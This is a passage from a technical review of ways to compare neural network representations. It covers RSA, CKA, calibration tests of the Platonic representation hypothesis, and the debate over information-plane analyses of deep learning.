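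The evidence for agreement across different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other and about 0.6 with the binary inputs. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and in the second experiment networks trained on it had a correlation of about 0.3 with those trained on the real encoding. Laakso and Cottrell think that shorter training probably caused this. The sequential encoding also contained part of the answer, because the list was sorted by colour.

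High correlations within an encoding could also arise because every network learned the same five labels, and so would tend to put samples with the same label close together. Townsend (2023) repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then tested this possibility on networks that recognise people from photographs. He calculated the correlation once over all photographs and once over the average point for each person.

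| Hidden units | Photographs | All points | Average point per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | CAFE | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | Yale | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | CAFE | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | Yale | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The small networks seem similar over all the photographs, yet they have almost nothing in common in how they arrange the people. Clustering each person's photographs together can produce such scores by itself. Suppose each network independently gives each person an arbitrary pattern of on and off units and uses it for all of that person's photographs. With 15 units, the middle of Townsend's range, two such networks would have a correlation of about 0.83 on the CAFE set (8 photographs of each of 10 people) and 0.77 on the Yale set (11 photographs of each of 15 people). These are close to the 0.83 and 0.74 that he measured.

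Garzón objected in 2003 that Laakso and Cottrell's method requires both networks to receive identical inputs, whereas two people can share the concept of a dog without having met the same dogs. Townsend points out that average points also help with this objection, because researchers can compare category averages even if the networks have no inputs in common.

### Brains and models

Neuroscientists faced a harder form of the same problem when comparing computational models with recordings of brain activity, because they had no rule for matching a model's units to cells or to voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scan measures. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a solution much like Laakso and Cottrell's. For each system, the researcher tabulates how differently it responds to the two stimuli in every pair, often as 1 − r,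 where r is the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The researcher then correlates the tables. Rosenberg had already done much of the first step by tabulating correlations between 48 phonemes, but he clustered his table instead of comparing it with a second one.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare systems with nothing physical in common. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe testing a model by comparing the table it predicts with the table from a brain region. They also list comparisons between individuals, between species, and between brains and behaviour as further uses. An early application, described in *Representational maps in the brain*, compared brain scans of people with recordings from single cells in monkeys. Both groups had seen pictures of animate and inanimate objects, and their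 tables for the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, matched well.

The tables contain enough structure to identify stimuli. Townsend describes a 2012 experiment in which Raizada and Connolly removed the labels from one person's table for eight categories. They tried all 40,320 possible labellings and kept the one that best fitted the average of the other people's tables. Across six people, the method labelled 44 of 48 patterns correctly, or 92%, compared with an expected 12.5% by guessing.

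Noise in brain recordings increases the expected squared distance between patterns by a predictable amount. If each of p channels has noise with variance σ², two measurements of the same pattern have an expected squared distance of 2pσ², though the true distance is 0. One remedy is to measure the two patterns being compared in two separate runs. The researcher calculates the difference between the patterns in each run, multiplies the two differences channel by channel and adds up the products. Since the noise in the two runs is independent, it averages out, and the expected sum is the true squared distance.

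Better distance measures don't remove errors shared between stimuli. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from brain scans puts spurious structure into the table of similarities, and they proposed a Bayesian method that reduces it. Artificial networks don't have this problem because researchers can read their activations exactly.

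### From similarity matrices to CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the alternative to canonical correlation that Kornblith and colleagues prefer, compares similarities instead of distances. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, with each unit's mean subtracted. The similarity of two inputs in X is the dot product of their rows, so the whole similarity matrix is K = XXᵀ, and for the other layer it is L = YYᵀ. Multiplying the matching entries of K and L and adding up the products gives a total that is large when both layers treat the same pairs as alike:

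Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ = trace(XXᵀYYᵀ) = trace(YᵀX XᵀY) = sum of the squared entries of XᵀY

The middle step works because moving a matrix from the end of a product to the front does not change the product's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each entry of XᵀY is, up to a constant factor, the covariance of one unit in X with one unit in Y. Comparing the layers input by input therefore gives the same total as comparing them unit by unit. Li and colleagues searched a table of unit-by-unit correlations for the best pairs, while CKA squares all the unit-by-unit covariances and adds them up.

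The total grows with the size of the activations, so the last step divides it by the corresponding totals for each layer with itself:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Because the units have a mean of zero, the entries of K also average to zero, and so do those of L. CKA is therefore exactly Pearson's correlation between the entries of the two similarity matrices, with each input's similarity to itself included.

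In the example of the cat, dog, car and lorry, A's centred outputs are ±1.5 for size and ±2 for vehicles, and B's are −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The entries of XᵀY are 3 and 16, and their squares sum to 265. ‖XᵀX‖ is √(9² + 16²) = 18.36 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 17, so CKA is 265/312 = 0.85. The correlation of distances was 0.80. Both measures use the same information, since the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, but they weight it differently.

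CKA has the same invariances as correlating distances. Kornblith and colleagues show how it differs from canonical correlation by writing both measures in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the two layers' patterns of activity along their principal components, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the corresponding variances (eigenvalues). Then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / size of the smaller layer

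CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

Canonical correlation and CKA can both be written as sums over every pair of principal components, one from each representation, that measure how far the two components' patterns across the inputs overlap. Canonical correlation counts each overlap equally, while CKA multiplies it by the variances of the two components.

The dot product is one measure of similarity between inputs. Another common one is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets the scale. With a small σ, only inputs very close together count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that this measure and the dot product gave similar results in most of their experiments.

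With certain choices of this function, the unnormalised score is zero only if the two representations are independent, as with mutual information. The score does not estimate mutual information, however, because an invertible non-linear transformation of a layer can change the score but not the mutual information.

### Finding the matching layer

If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, the fourth layer of one should presumably resemble the other's fourth layer more than its third or seventh. Kornblith and colleagues turned this expectation into a test. They trained ten convolutional networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10. For every layer of every network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often the two layers were in the same position.

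| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with distance kernel, σ = 0.2 | 80.6% |
| CKA with distance kernel, σ = 0.4 | 99.1% |
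| CKA with distance kernel, σ = 0.8 | 99.3% |

The values of σ are fractions of the median distance between inputs. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. Most forms of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) did hardly better, and the mean correlation did much worse, so it must have systematically favoured the wrong layers. One likely reason is that chance correlation inflates CCA most in the widest layers, so layers throughout the network would be matched to them.

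A further experiment fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the design behind most language models, whose layers all had the same width. This time every measure did clearly better than chance, and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best. CKA's large advantage is therefore limited to networks whose layers differ in width.

The test also assumes that layers at the same position in two networks should match. Two networks could divide computation differently between their layers, and a measure that detected this would score lower. The test shows that CKA picks up something consistent about a layer's position, but a measure of any such property would pass, even if the network never uses that property.

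Kornblith and colleagues also made a network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. By CKA, more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, so they seemed to be adding little usable information. To check this independently, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer. As the CKA scores suggested, classifier accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

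### When the inputs are confounded

Two systems can arrange a set of inputs in the same way for different reasons. If the shiny objects in a set of pictures tend to be round, a system that responds only to shininess and one that responds only to shape will have similar tables of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They also describe a related modulation effect, in which the similarity score can change greatly with the choice of test inputs even though the systems stay the same.

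They first demonstrated both effects with two mathematical functions and a few clusters of points. One function makes similarity depend on the straight-line distance between two points, and the other on the angle between them. The two tables were highly correlated on a set where distant points also lie at different angles, but the correlation was low on another set from the same population, where distance and angle were unrelated.

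In a second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in the usual way and recorded how far apart it placed the ten classes. They then added a single coloured pixel to every image, in a position set by the image's class, and trained new networks on these images. In one version, the distances between the ten pixel positions followed the distances between the classes in the normal network. In a second version, the pixel distances were unrelated to the class distances, and in a third they were reversed.

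All the networks trained with the pixel classified the altered images perfectly but did no better than chance when the pixel was missing, so they relied only on the pixel. The normal network did equally well with and without it. Yet when the pixel positions followed the normal network's distances, the RSA score between the pixel-trained network and the normal one was about as high on the altered images as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for the other two versions, and it was low for all three on images without the pixel.

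Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the comparison with published recordings from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex in place of the normal network. They placed a small patch on each image according to the distances between the recorded responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as one trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures. From these scores alone, a researcher would have no reason to think the second network was the better model of vision.

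The researchers placed the confound where it would do the most harm, so these experiments do not show how often it happens by accident. Dujmović and colleagues answer that natural categories come in hierarchies. Dogs and cats are closer to each other than to ships in shape, colour and texture. Systems that use different features may therefore treat the same inputs as alike because every feature follows the same hierarchy. To test this, the researchers placed pixels according to the hierarchy alone, without copying any system's distances. They consider misleadingly high scores highly plausible in practice.

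Changing the images helps here, but measuring distances more accurately does not, because the activations of the pixel networks contain no noise. Images without the pixel exposed the difference at once. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to manipulate images in ways guided by a theory, although this can only reveal confounds that someone has thought of.

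The disagreement is partly about what a representation is. If the content of a state consists of its relations to other states, as Laakso and Cottrell hold, then the pixel network and the normal network share content on the altered images. Dujmović and colleagues hold that a representation is a relation between an internal state and something in the world. On this view, the pixel network represents a pixel and the normal network represents an object, however closely their distances match. This view fits the experiment better, because the distances did not predict what either network would do once the pixel was removed.

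### Large directions and distant inputs

Because CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of both components, a few large components can determine the whole score. Suppose a layer represents two unrelated features with variances of 9 and 1. A second layer has the same variances but shares only one of these features. The table gives the scores for the two possible cases, including a score based on Procrustes alignment, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible.

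| Shared feature | Mean squared canonical correlation | Procrustes score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Small only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With CKA, the large feature hides the small one almost completely. In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether this matters for real models by deleting principal components from the layers of BERT, a language model. CKA hardly changed until a probe had already lost much of its accuracy. Procrustes alignment did surprisingly well in their tests, perhaps because it favors large components less strongly than CKA does.

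Kornblith and colleagues weighted components by variance partly because networks agree on the large ones. Another reason was that distances that depend on those components are useful in other tasks, such as judging whether two images look alike to people. A measure that follows variance would be correct if variance reflected importance.

Experiments by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, published in 2024 and 2025, suggest that variance is a poor guide to importance. They trained networks to compute an easy feature of the input and a hard one, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The networks learned both, but the easy feature accounted for more of the variance in the hidden layer. Two networks that share the easy feature but differ in the hard one would therefore look nearly identical by the arithmetic in the table, though the hard feature might be the one a researcher cares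 about.

A single input can have a similarly large effect. Two unrelated layers, each with ten units of equal variance, have a CKA of about 0.01 over 1,000 inputs. If the same input is moved in both layers until it is 20 times as far from the centre as a typical input, CKA rises to about 0.47, although the layers are still unrelated on the other 999. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that CKA also changes when a group of points moves in a way that leaves the classes just as easy to separate, so a low score doesn't prove that two layers differ in anything the network uses.

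Researchers can check for both problems by removing the largest components, or the most distant inputs, and recalculating the score to see how much it depends on them. Giving every component equal weight is not a general solution, because it turns CKA back into a form of canonical correlation. Chance inflates canonical correlation scores, which is why that method failed the layer-matching test.

### Whether large models converge

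In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. They supported it with similarity scores that rose with the models' ability. The dispute that followed is largely about what those scores measure.

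Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways in which larger models receive higher scores without being more alike. One is width. For two unrelated layers with d independent units of equal variance, the expected CKA on n inputs is approximately

d / (n + d)

Huh's comparisons used 1,024 pairs of images and texts, and the ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. By this formula, chance alone would give a CKA of 0.16 for the narrowest models and 0.89 for the widest. The real chance values are lower because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Still, CKA is evidently subject to the inflation that Kornblith and colleagues criticised in canonical correlation. It can tell two layers apart when they have more units than there are inputs, but the CKA expected by chance changes with the ratio of width to inputs.

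Depth also makes a high score by chance more likely, because studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two models with 48 layers each give 2,304. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the effects of width and depth add up.

To correct for width, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random text, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 200 times and take the level that only about 5% of the scores exceed as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is then

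(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

After calibration, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. The correction for depth applies the same shuffle to all layers of the model, finds the highest score over all pairs of layers, and takes the threshold from these maxima over repeated shuffles. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would still favour deep models.

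They applied this to 204 pairs of models from three families of language models and five families of image models. For each measure, they calculated how closely the similarity between models followed the language models' ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
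| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The last two measures compare only small neighbourhoods. The mutual nearest neighbour score is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. In the example of the cat, dog, car and lorry, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score is a perfect 1, while CKA is 0.85.

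Chance has little effect on neighbour scores. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, regardless of layer width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 1%.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement. When they made the distance kernel's scale so small that only close pairs counted, calibrated CKA showed no agreement, so the models do not seem to share the exact distances between neighbours either. They call convergence on neighbours the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It refines the Platonic hypothesis into a weaker claim without contradicting it, since models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with video models, though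 only the larger video models showed a clear trend.

The negative half of this conclusion is less certain than the positive half. A correlation of 0.45 is lower than 0.86 but not zero. Calibration is also least able to detect agreement in the widest models, where the threshold is highest. Repeating the comparison with many more inputs would lower the threshold and give a fairer test. The language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, also date from 2022 and 2023, so the result provides little evidence about whether the much more capable models of 2026 have converged.

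Gröger and colleagues also review evaluations of similarity measures, including two that Klabunde's group published in 2025, and report that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. The choice of measure can change which model appears to match the brain best. Some researchers have responded by relying even less on exact distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, extend RSA with summaries that include topology, roughly the pattern of what is connected to what, hoping to ignore noise and differences between individual brains. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair cannot capture the shape of the whole space.

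None of these corrections deals with confounded inputs. Shuffling tests whether two models agree more than they would if their inputs were unrelated, and a network that detects only a well-placed pixel would pass this test. Image and language models could also agree on neighbours only because both group inputs by broad topic. If both models put birds with birds and bridges with bridges, their neighbours will overlap far more than chance predicts, even if they don't agree at all on which birds are alike. Shuffling texts only among images of the same topic would test whether the models also agree within topics.

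## The information plane: how much a layer keeps about its input and its label

Mutual information can measure how much information a single layer keeps about its input and how much of that information matters for the task, which similarity scores between layers cannot. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed describing each layer T by two numbers: its mutual information with the input, I(X; T), and with the label, I(T; Y). The information plane is a plot of one against the other.

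In 2017 an experiment with this plot seemed to explain why deep networks generalise, or do well on inputs outside their training data. Most later studies that took a position rejected this explanation, largely because of how mutual information behaves in a network without noise.

### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a definition of a good summary. A summary T of an input X should keep what X reveals about a label Y and drop as much of the rest as possible. The best T minimises

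I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label is worth. Suppose the input is a cat, a dog, a car or a lorry with equal probability, and the label is "animal" or "vehicle". Four possible summaries then score as follows:

| What T keeps | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | Objective with β = 2 | Objective with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
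| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Smaller or larger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 2, the best of these summaries keeps only the difference between animals and vehicles. With β = 0.5, a bit about the label counts for less than the bit about the input needed to get it, so the best summary is empty.

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this to the layers of a network. The data processing inequality implies that neither a layer's information about the input, I(X; T), nor its information about the label, I(T; Y), can increase from one layer to the next, so successive layers can only move left or down on the plane. In a good network, each layer would drop a lot of information about the input and hardly any about the label.

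They also argued that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". Their argument uses a bound on how far the label information measured on a training sample can exceed the true value. The bound is proportional to

K × number of labels / √n

where n is the number of training examples and K is the effective number of different states of the layer, roughly 2 to the power I(X; T). Take two labels and 10,000 examples, and ignore the constant factor. A layer that keeps 12 bits about its input has K = 4,096 and a bound of 82 bits, which is useless because the label has at most 1 bit. A layer that keeps 4 bits has K = 16 and a bound of 0.32 bits.

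This argument shows that compression makes a guarantee about generalisation possible. But the bound describes the worst case, so a network without compression may still generalise well.

### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on a task small enough to list every input. Each input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary values, which represent 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. The label is 0 or 1 and depends on a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere rotates. Patterns that are rotations of each other form a group, and there are 64 groups, so a layer that kept only the group would hold at most 6 of the input's 12 bits and lose no information about the label. The researchers made the label very slightly random, which left 0.99 bits of mutual information between input and label.

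The network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples, and repeated the training with 50 sets of random starting weights. At many points in training, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and used all 4,096 patterns to calculate each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label.

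When the researchers trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers moved through the plane in two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), they gained information about the label. They then lost information about the input over thousands of epochs, in the compression phase. The 50 networks followed similar paths, and their layers ended close to the theoretical optimum for the bottleneck objective.

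Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training method. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights moved steadily in one direction. After that, the variation dominated, and the weights wandered almost at random while the training error stayed low. They argued that this wandering maximises the uncertainty about the input once the layer's activity is known, which is the same as minimising I(X; T). They believed that compression was largely why the network did not overfit, that is, learn accidental features of its training examples.

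The theory also offered a reason for having many layers. If the time needed for random wandering grows exponentially with the amount of compression, splitting the compression across layers is faster. Six units of compression would take about e⁶ = 403 steps in one layer, but only about 6e = 16 steps if six layers each did one unit. In the experiment, a network with one hidden layer had not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while a network with six hidden layers reached the full label information within 400.

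Networks trained on only 5% of the patterns fit the theory less well. They also compressed, but they lost information about the label as they did so, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute this overfitting largely to the compression phase. So even on their account, compression helps only if the network discards information that is irrelevant to the label.

They also concluded that attempts to interpret single units "can be meaningless", because many different networks reach nearly the same points in the plane. But the plane's two numbers describe whole layers, so they can't show any agreement between single units in different networks, such as the small share of universal neurons in GPT2.

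### What the experiment measured

The network adds no noise, so the input completely determines the binned activations B of a layer. No uncertainty about B remains once X is known, and therefore

I(X; B) = H(B) − H(B | X) = H(B)

The horizontal axis shows the entropy of the binned layer, which measures how evenly the input patterns are spread over the combinations of bins. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, the entropy is at most 12 bits, and it reaches 12 only if each pattern falls in a different combination.

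Without the bins, every layer would keep 12 bits of information about the input, or an infinite amount if the inputs were continuous, because the network is deterministic. Halving the width of the bins adds about one bit to the entropy of a unit with a continuous range of outputs, so the entropy grows without limit as the bins get narrower.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) checked this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* by making the bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic allows, which gives roughly 2³² bins per unit instead of 30. Most layers kept 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. Information fell only in the smallest layers near the output, late in training, when some activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer stored them as equal.

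A single unit shows why the estimate with 30 bins falls. Let the unit's output be tanh(wx), where the input x is equally likely to be ±1, ±2, ±3 or ±4. Each bin is 1/15 wide, so every output above 14/15, or 0.933, lands in the last bin. The table gives the outputs for positive inputs, and those for negative inputs mirror them. The last column is for a rectified unit, max(0, wx), with bins of the same width.

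| Weight w | tanh outputs for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bins occupied | Estimate for tanh (bits) | Estimate for rectified unit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.29, 0.54, 0.72, 0.83 | 8 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.66, 0.92, 0.98, 1.00 | 6 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.96, 1.00, 1.00 | 4 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.96, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

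The true mutual information between the tanh unit and its input is 3 bits in every row. As the weight grows, the estimate rises from 1 bit to 3 and then falls back to 1, because the outputs first spread over the bins and then crowd into the two at the ends. If the label is the sign of x, the estimated label information is 1 bit throughout. A researcher who saw only the estimates would conclude that the unit had discarded everything irrelevant to the label, when it had in fact kept all 3 bits.

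The rectified unit sends the four negative inputs to zero and spreads the others further and further apart. Its estimated mutual information rises to the true value of 2 bits and stays there.

Binning can also break the data processing inequality, because the researcher bins each layer separately and the next layer never receives the binned values. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, a review by Bernhard Geiger, describes a network with layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. The estimated information about the input was lower in the third layer than in the fourth throughout training, because two units have fewer possible combinations of bins than twelve.

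### Changing the activation function and the training method

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with rectified units and divided the range between the lowest and highest activations seen during training into 100 bins. The network learned the task well, but information about the input increased in every rectified layer, with no sign of a compression phase.

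The same difference between tanh and rectified units appeared with two estimators that do not use bins, one of them the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues. It also appeared in a larger network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, though only in a single training run. Softsign, which levels off more gradually than tanh at both ends, gave modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed version of the rectified unit, gave none.

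Compression in the tanh network also depended on where the bins were placed. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over a unit's total input instead of its output, most layers no longer compressed. The network itself does not use bins, so it gives no reason to prefer either spacing.

They next tested whether networks that compress also generalise better. In linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged, researchers can calculate mutual information exactly if they assume some Gaussian noise in the hidden layer. None of the linear networks they tested compressed, yet some generalised well and others overfitted badly. The original tanh network compressed and generalised, but a tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed and overfitted. A network can therefore generalise or overfit whether or not it compresses.

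A simple linear network shows why compression is only loosely linked to generalisation. Its output is w₂w₁x, and its single hidden unit equals w₁x. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so the network generalises equally well. But if x is Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the researcher assumes noise with a variance of 1 in the hidden unit, the mutual information between the input and the hidden unit is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²). It falls from 3.33 bits at w₁ = 10 to 0.5 bits at w₁ = 1. The amount of compression therefore depends partly on the scale of the hidden layer, which can change without affecting the network's output.

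The explanation by random wandering also failed a direct test. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples for every update and so has no randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The change from steady to noisy gradients also occurred in rectified networks that did not compress. Saxe and colleagues also argue that although random wandering may produce a maximum-entropy distribution of weights across many training runs, the weights from any one run need not leave the most uncertainty about the input.

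Another of their experiments partly supports the intuition behind the bottleneck. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were only noise. The layer's information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input kept rising. The network did discard irrelevant information, but it did so while fitting the labels, and the total plotted on the horizontal axis did not show it.

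Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv disputed these findings during the paper's public review. They argued that Saxe and colleagues had missed the compression in rectified networks because they had estimated mutual information poorly. Some later estimators did find compression in rectified networks, which gives this argument some support. It doesn't support the original result, however, because the true value in the noiseless tanh network stays at 12 bits, so a perfect estimator would show no compression.

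In the 2017 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had themselves proposed introducing noise by treating the output of an S-shaped unit as the probability that the unit is on. The mutual information would then be finite and could change in training. But they calculated it for the hidden layers from the binned outputs, not from these probabilities.

### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, so that each layer loses information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that this noise is part of the network, not only of the analysis, because the network is trained with the noisy activations.

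A noisy network is useful evidence about ordinary networks only if it behaves like them. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network made an average of 50 errors on the validation images. The average was also 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, then 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. At low noise, the activations were also similar to those of the ordinary network.

Estimating the information still took many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats in one of their plots. They used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the result.

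On the 12-input task, the noisy tanh network compressed its input. In plots of the activations in its fifth hidden layer, which has three units, the points for different inputs spread out until about epoch 28, and information about the input rose. From about epoch 80, the points gathered into clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the information fell. Noise makes nearby points hard to tell apart, so the layer carries less information about its input when the points move closer together.

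Goldfeld and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the binned activations and found that it rose and fell with the true mutual information of the noisy network. They conclude that the earlier experiments had tracked clustering. The 2017 plots therefore showed a real change in how the layers arranged their inputs, but not the loss of information that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

Clustering can occur without units that saturate at both ends. A linear version of the noisy network also compressed, partly by projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions. So did a two-unit network with leaky rectified units, which never level off. These results correct the conclusion that Saxe and colleagues drew from their own linear networks. The noisy network with ordinary rectified units showed almost no compression, because some inputs gathered at zero while others moved further apart.

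The amount of noise matters as much as the width of the bins did. If the noise is large, points in the same cluster are indistinguishable from the start, so drawing them closer doesn't lower the information. Moving the clusters apart still raises it, so a network that is clustering its inputs can appear to gain information throughout training.

Goldfeld and colleagues' evidence on generalisation agrees with that of Saxe and colleagues. They trained one network with a method that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented the units from saturating, and compression almost disappeared. This network reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the one that compressed. In the compressing network, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still losing information. One comparison of two networks is weak evidence for a general rule, and Goldfeld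 and colleagues say only that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

### Estimators for larger layers

With enough units, binning fails in the opposite way from how it failed in the 12-input experiment. In the MNIST network, Goldfeld and colleagues divided each unit's output into only two bins, but nearly all of the 10,000 images still had their own combination of bins, so the estimate stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training. Distances between activations showed clear clustering by digit in the two fully connected layers, so the estimate failed to detect the change it was supposed to measure.

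Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* places the edges of the bins at percentiles of the activations, separately for each layer and epoch. In the one-unit example, such bins could keep the eight outputs apart at every weight, so the estimate would stay at 3 bits and growing weights alone would no longer look like compression. With these bins, some rectified networks showed compression and others did not, depending on their starting weights, and on average there was none. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, produced compression. Compression correlated with generalisation only in the final layer, where a network produces fewer different patterns of output as it grows more confident.

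A second approach replaces probabilities with the similarity matrix of a layer. Yu and colleagues scale the matrix so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and then treat the eigenvalues as if they were probabilities:

S = log₂(Σ λᵅ) / (1 − α), with α = 1.01

For α close to 1, this is nearly the ordinary entropy formula. If a layer's activations for a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry are completely dissimilar, the four eigenvalues are 1/4 each and S is 2 bits. If the cat and dog activations are identical, and so are the car and lorry activations, but the two pairs are completely dissimilar, two eigenvalues are 1/2, the others are 0, and S is 1 bit. Combining the matrices for the input and the layer gives a substitute for mutual information. The method needs no bins, but needs a scale for deciding which activations count as similar.

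Yu and colleagues found no compression in a small convolutional network, even though its units saturate at both ends. Wickstrøm and colleagues used a related method with a learned scale and found compression in a small fully connected network with either tanh or rectified units. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues' estimator did not scale to the widths of standard image networks such as VGG and ResNet.

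A third approach, from Butakov and colleagues, compresses high-dimensional variables with a second network, adds noise as Goldfeld and colleagues did, and estimates the mutual information between the compressed versions. This let them analyse a convolutional network closer to realistic size, where they reported features of the training path that earlier work had not shown. By the data processing inequality, compressing the input can lower but never raise its true mutual information with the layer, so the estimate can miss information that the second network discarded.

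*InfoQ* (2025) combines lossy compression of the input with sliced mutual information, which averages the mutual information between one-dimensional projections of two variables. It measures how reducing the numerical precision of one layer changes the information elsewhere in a network. A consistent score may be enough for this practical purpose, even if its absolute value means little.

Geiger's review also covers several other methods, and their results do not agree any better:

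| How the researchers obtained a finite value | Network | Did information about the input fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Bins combined with random hashing | Fully connected, tanh or rectified | Yes |
| Added noise and a neural estimator | Fully connected, tanh or rectified | Only with weight decay |
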